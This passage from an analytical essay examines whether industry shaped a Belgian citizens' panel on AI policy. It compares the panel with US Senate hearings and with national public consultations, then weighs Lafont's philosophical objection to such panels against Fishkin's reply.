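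| Global agreements | EU leadership on ethics, climate and social justice, at little cost to the pace of development | Mixed | No |
| Human in the loop | People involved throughout important decisions, not only at the end | Mixed: much of the cost falls on users such as hospitals | Slightly, it goes beyond the Act |

Only the message on research entirely suits developers, and only the one on the environment is mostly against their interests. The rest combine things developers would like with things they would not, so counting messages for and against the industry is not a useful way to judge its influence.

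Individual demands can be hard to classify. In the economic message, members wrote that monopolies "are not sustainable in the long run" and proposed taxing only the profits from AI, so as not to slow business growth. A company with 100 million euros of AI sales and no profit would pay nothing, whereas a 3 per cent tax on sales would cost it 3 million. This is a concession to fast-growing companies, which often make losses, and Petit and Oleart count minimal taxation among the panel's business-friendly themes. But the members may have meant a tax in addition to the ordinary ones, and they also suggested a robot tax in their message on work.

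The panelists added a disclaimer that they had not fully developed their views on economic power, and asked for a separate panel on the subject. Their economic message is therefore better evidence that they ran out of time than of whether industry influenced them.

The panel will also seem milder to a reader who concentrates on the report's visions than to one who reads its lists of "avenues to explore". Petit and Oleart found 14 references to concerns about AI's risks across the nine texts, but thought that the visions gave priority to European leadership in a global race. The lists contain several of the toughest demands, including the environmental fines, the verification of training data and the power to withdraw products.

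Taken together, the messages suggest that the members had accepted the convener's aim of European competitiveness rather than adopted the wishes of American developers. This fits the second premise of the citizenwashing argument better than the first, but it does not show whether the members accepted that aim because of the programme.

### Compared with what?

A panel that shows signs of industry influence might still be less influenced than other ways governments seek advice. Two studies, one of a legislature and one of public consultations, allow a rough comparison.

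Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas, and senators adopted all three: that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senator Cory Booker also used the metaphor of the genie out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," although two of the expert witnesses had signed a letter calling for one.

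Some senators were less careful than the witnesses. Altman told them that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or solve climate change, but in a later hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Professional politicians with research staff can apparently adopt developers' framing as easily as people chosen by lottery.

Leach writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants, which does not match the total of 21. The study lists eight witnesses as being in the technology industry, three as partly in it and two as formerly in it, so the industry's share is between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on whether the last two groups are counted. The list includes no trade unionist. But a witness's employer is again a poor guide to their opinions. The most extravagant claim, that human-level AI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, came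 from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the letter calling for a pause. Leach also looked specifically for industry-dominated ideas and illustrated them with chosen quotations, so the study does not show how often senators resisted them.

The other comparison comes from *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comments on AI. Anyone could respond, so the results depended on who heard about the invitation and had time to write. Colombia allowed just over a week, and most of its 73 respondents were academics. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few.

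| Channel | Who was heard | Share from business | Who wrote the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel | 35 listed speakers and experts | At least 31% | 60 members chosen by lottery |
| US Senate hearings | 21 witnesses | 38–62% | No joint conclusions |
| Australian consultation | 447 published submissions | 30% | Officials |
| US consultation | 326 comments | 12% | Officials |
| Colombian consultation | 73 respondents | 25%, including unions | Officials |

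The American consultation was not necessarily the least influenced by industry, although it had the smallest share of business respondents. Companies can employ specialists to write long submissions, and officials may give these more weight than a paragraph from an anonymous artist. On a panel, company witnesses speak to the members, who then write the conclusions without the witnesses. This is an advantage of panels, provided the members also hear from the industry's critics.

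Aaronson and Moreno criticise the consultations for reaching less than 1 per cent of the population. Panels reach an even smaller share. The people the Australian government heard from were a share of its population nearly four times as large as the 60 members of the Belgian panel were of theirs. Panels do, however, offer a better cross-section of the public.

In their judgement, none of the three governments truly responded to what people said. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. Australia deserves more credit, because it published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. The Belgian foreign ministry promised only to pass the members' work on to politicians. Conveners who want to rebut the charge of citizenwashing could follow Australia's example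 and publish what they did about each recommendation.

### Lafont's objection and a defender's reply

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to panels on grounds that would apply even if no company had influenced them. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people who did not take part should not have to defer blindly to those who did. Deference is blind in this sense if a person has no reason to expect the panel to decide as they would have with the same information. She compares such deference to choosing a representative by tossing a coin.

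Someone who understands nothing about AI can reasonably, rather than blindly, defer to a trade union or party that shares their values. But panels contain people with opposing values, and Lafont says that an outsider has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. She therefore objects to panels that make binding decisions, or whose advice voters are supposed to accept on trust, but supports panels that give the wider public arguments to consider.

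One reply is that if a representative panel splits 80 to 20, someone who knows nothing else about the issue could expect to agree with the majority four times out of five. Lafont accepts that deferring to a majority is not blind if one has reason to think it will usually produce the decisions one wants. But most people also know their own situation. An illustrator whose work was used to train an image generator has little reason to expect a majority of non-illustrators to share their interests.

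The Belgian members passed every message almost unanimously. This left hardly any minority to identify with, but it doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because members who had all heard the same one-sided information would also be expected to agree. A reader who can't rule this out has little reason to assume that the members' agreement reflects their values.

James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling and directs the Stanford laboratory that ran Meta's forums, has an obvious interest in defending such forums. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) replies that deference need not be blind if outsiders can see why the participants changed their minds. In a 2011 Japanese poll on pensions, for example, support for replacing the state system with individual funds fell from 69 to 29 per cent once participants had considered the risk of investing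 for their own retirement. Anyone can judge whether that reason applies to them. Fishkin adds that governments have to act on some version of public opinion, and that ordinary polls mostly record impressions of headlines.

The Belgian report meets his condition on some subjects but not on others. On deepfakes, members explained that people can no longer tell real images from false ones, and that fakes ruin reputations and influence elections. An outsider can weigh those reasons. But nobody explained why members came to see AI as much less of a threat to jobs, so anyone who took comfort from that change would be deferring blindly. A convener could prevent this by asking members at the end to explain each large change of opinion and name the witness or document that persuaded them.
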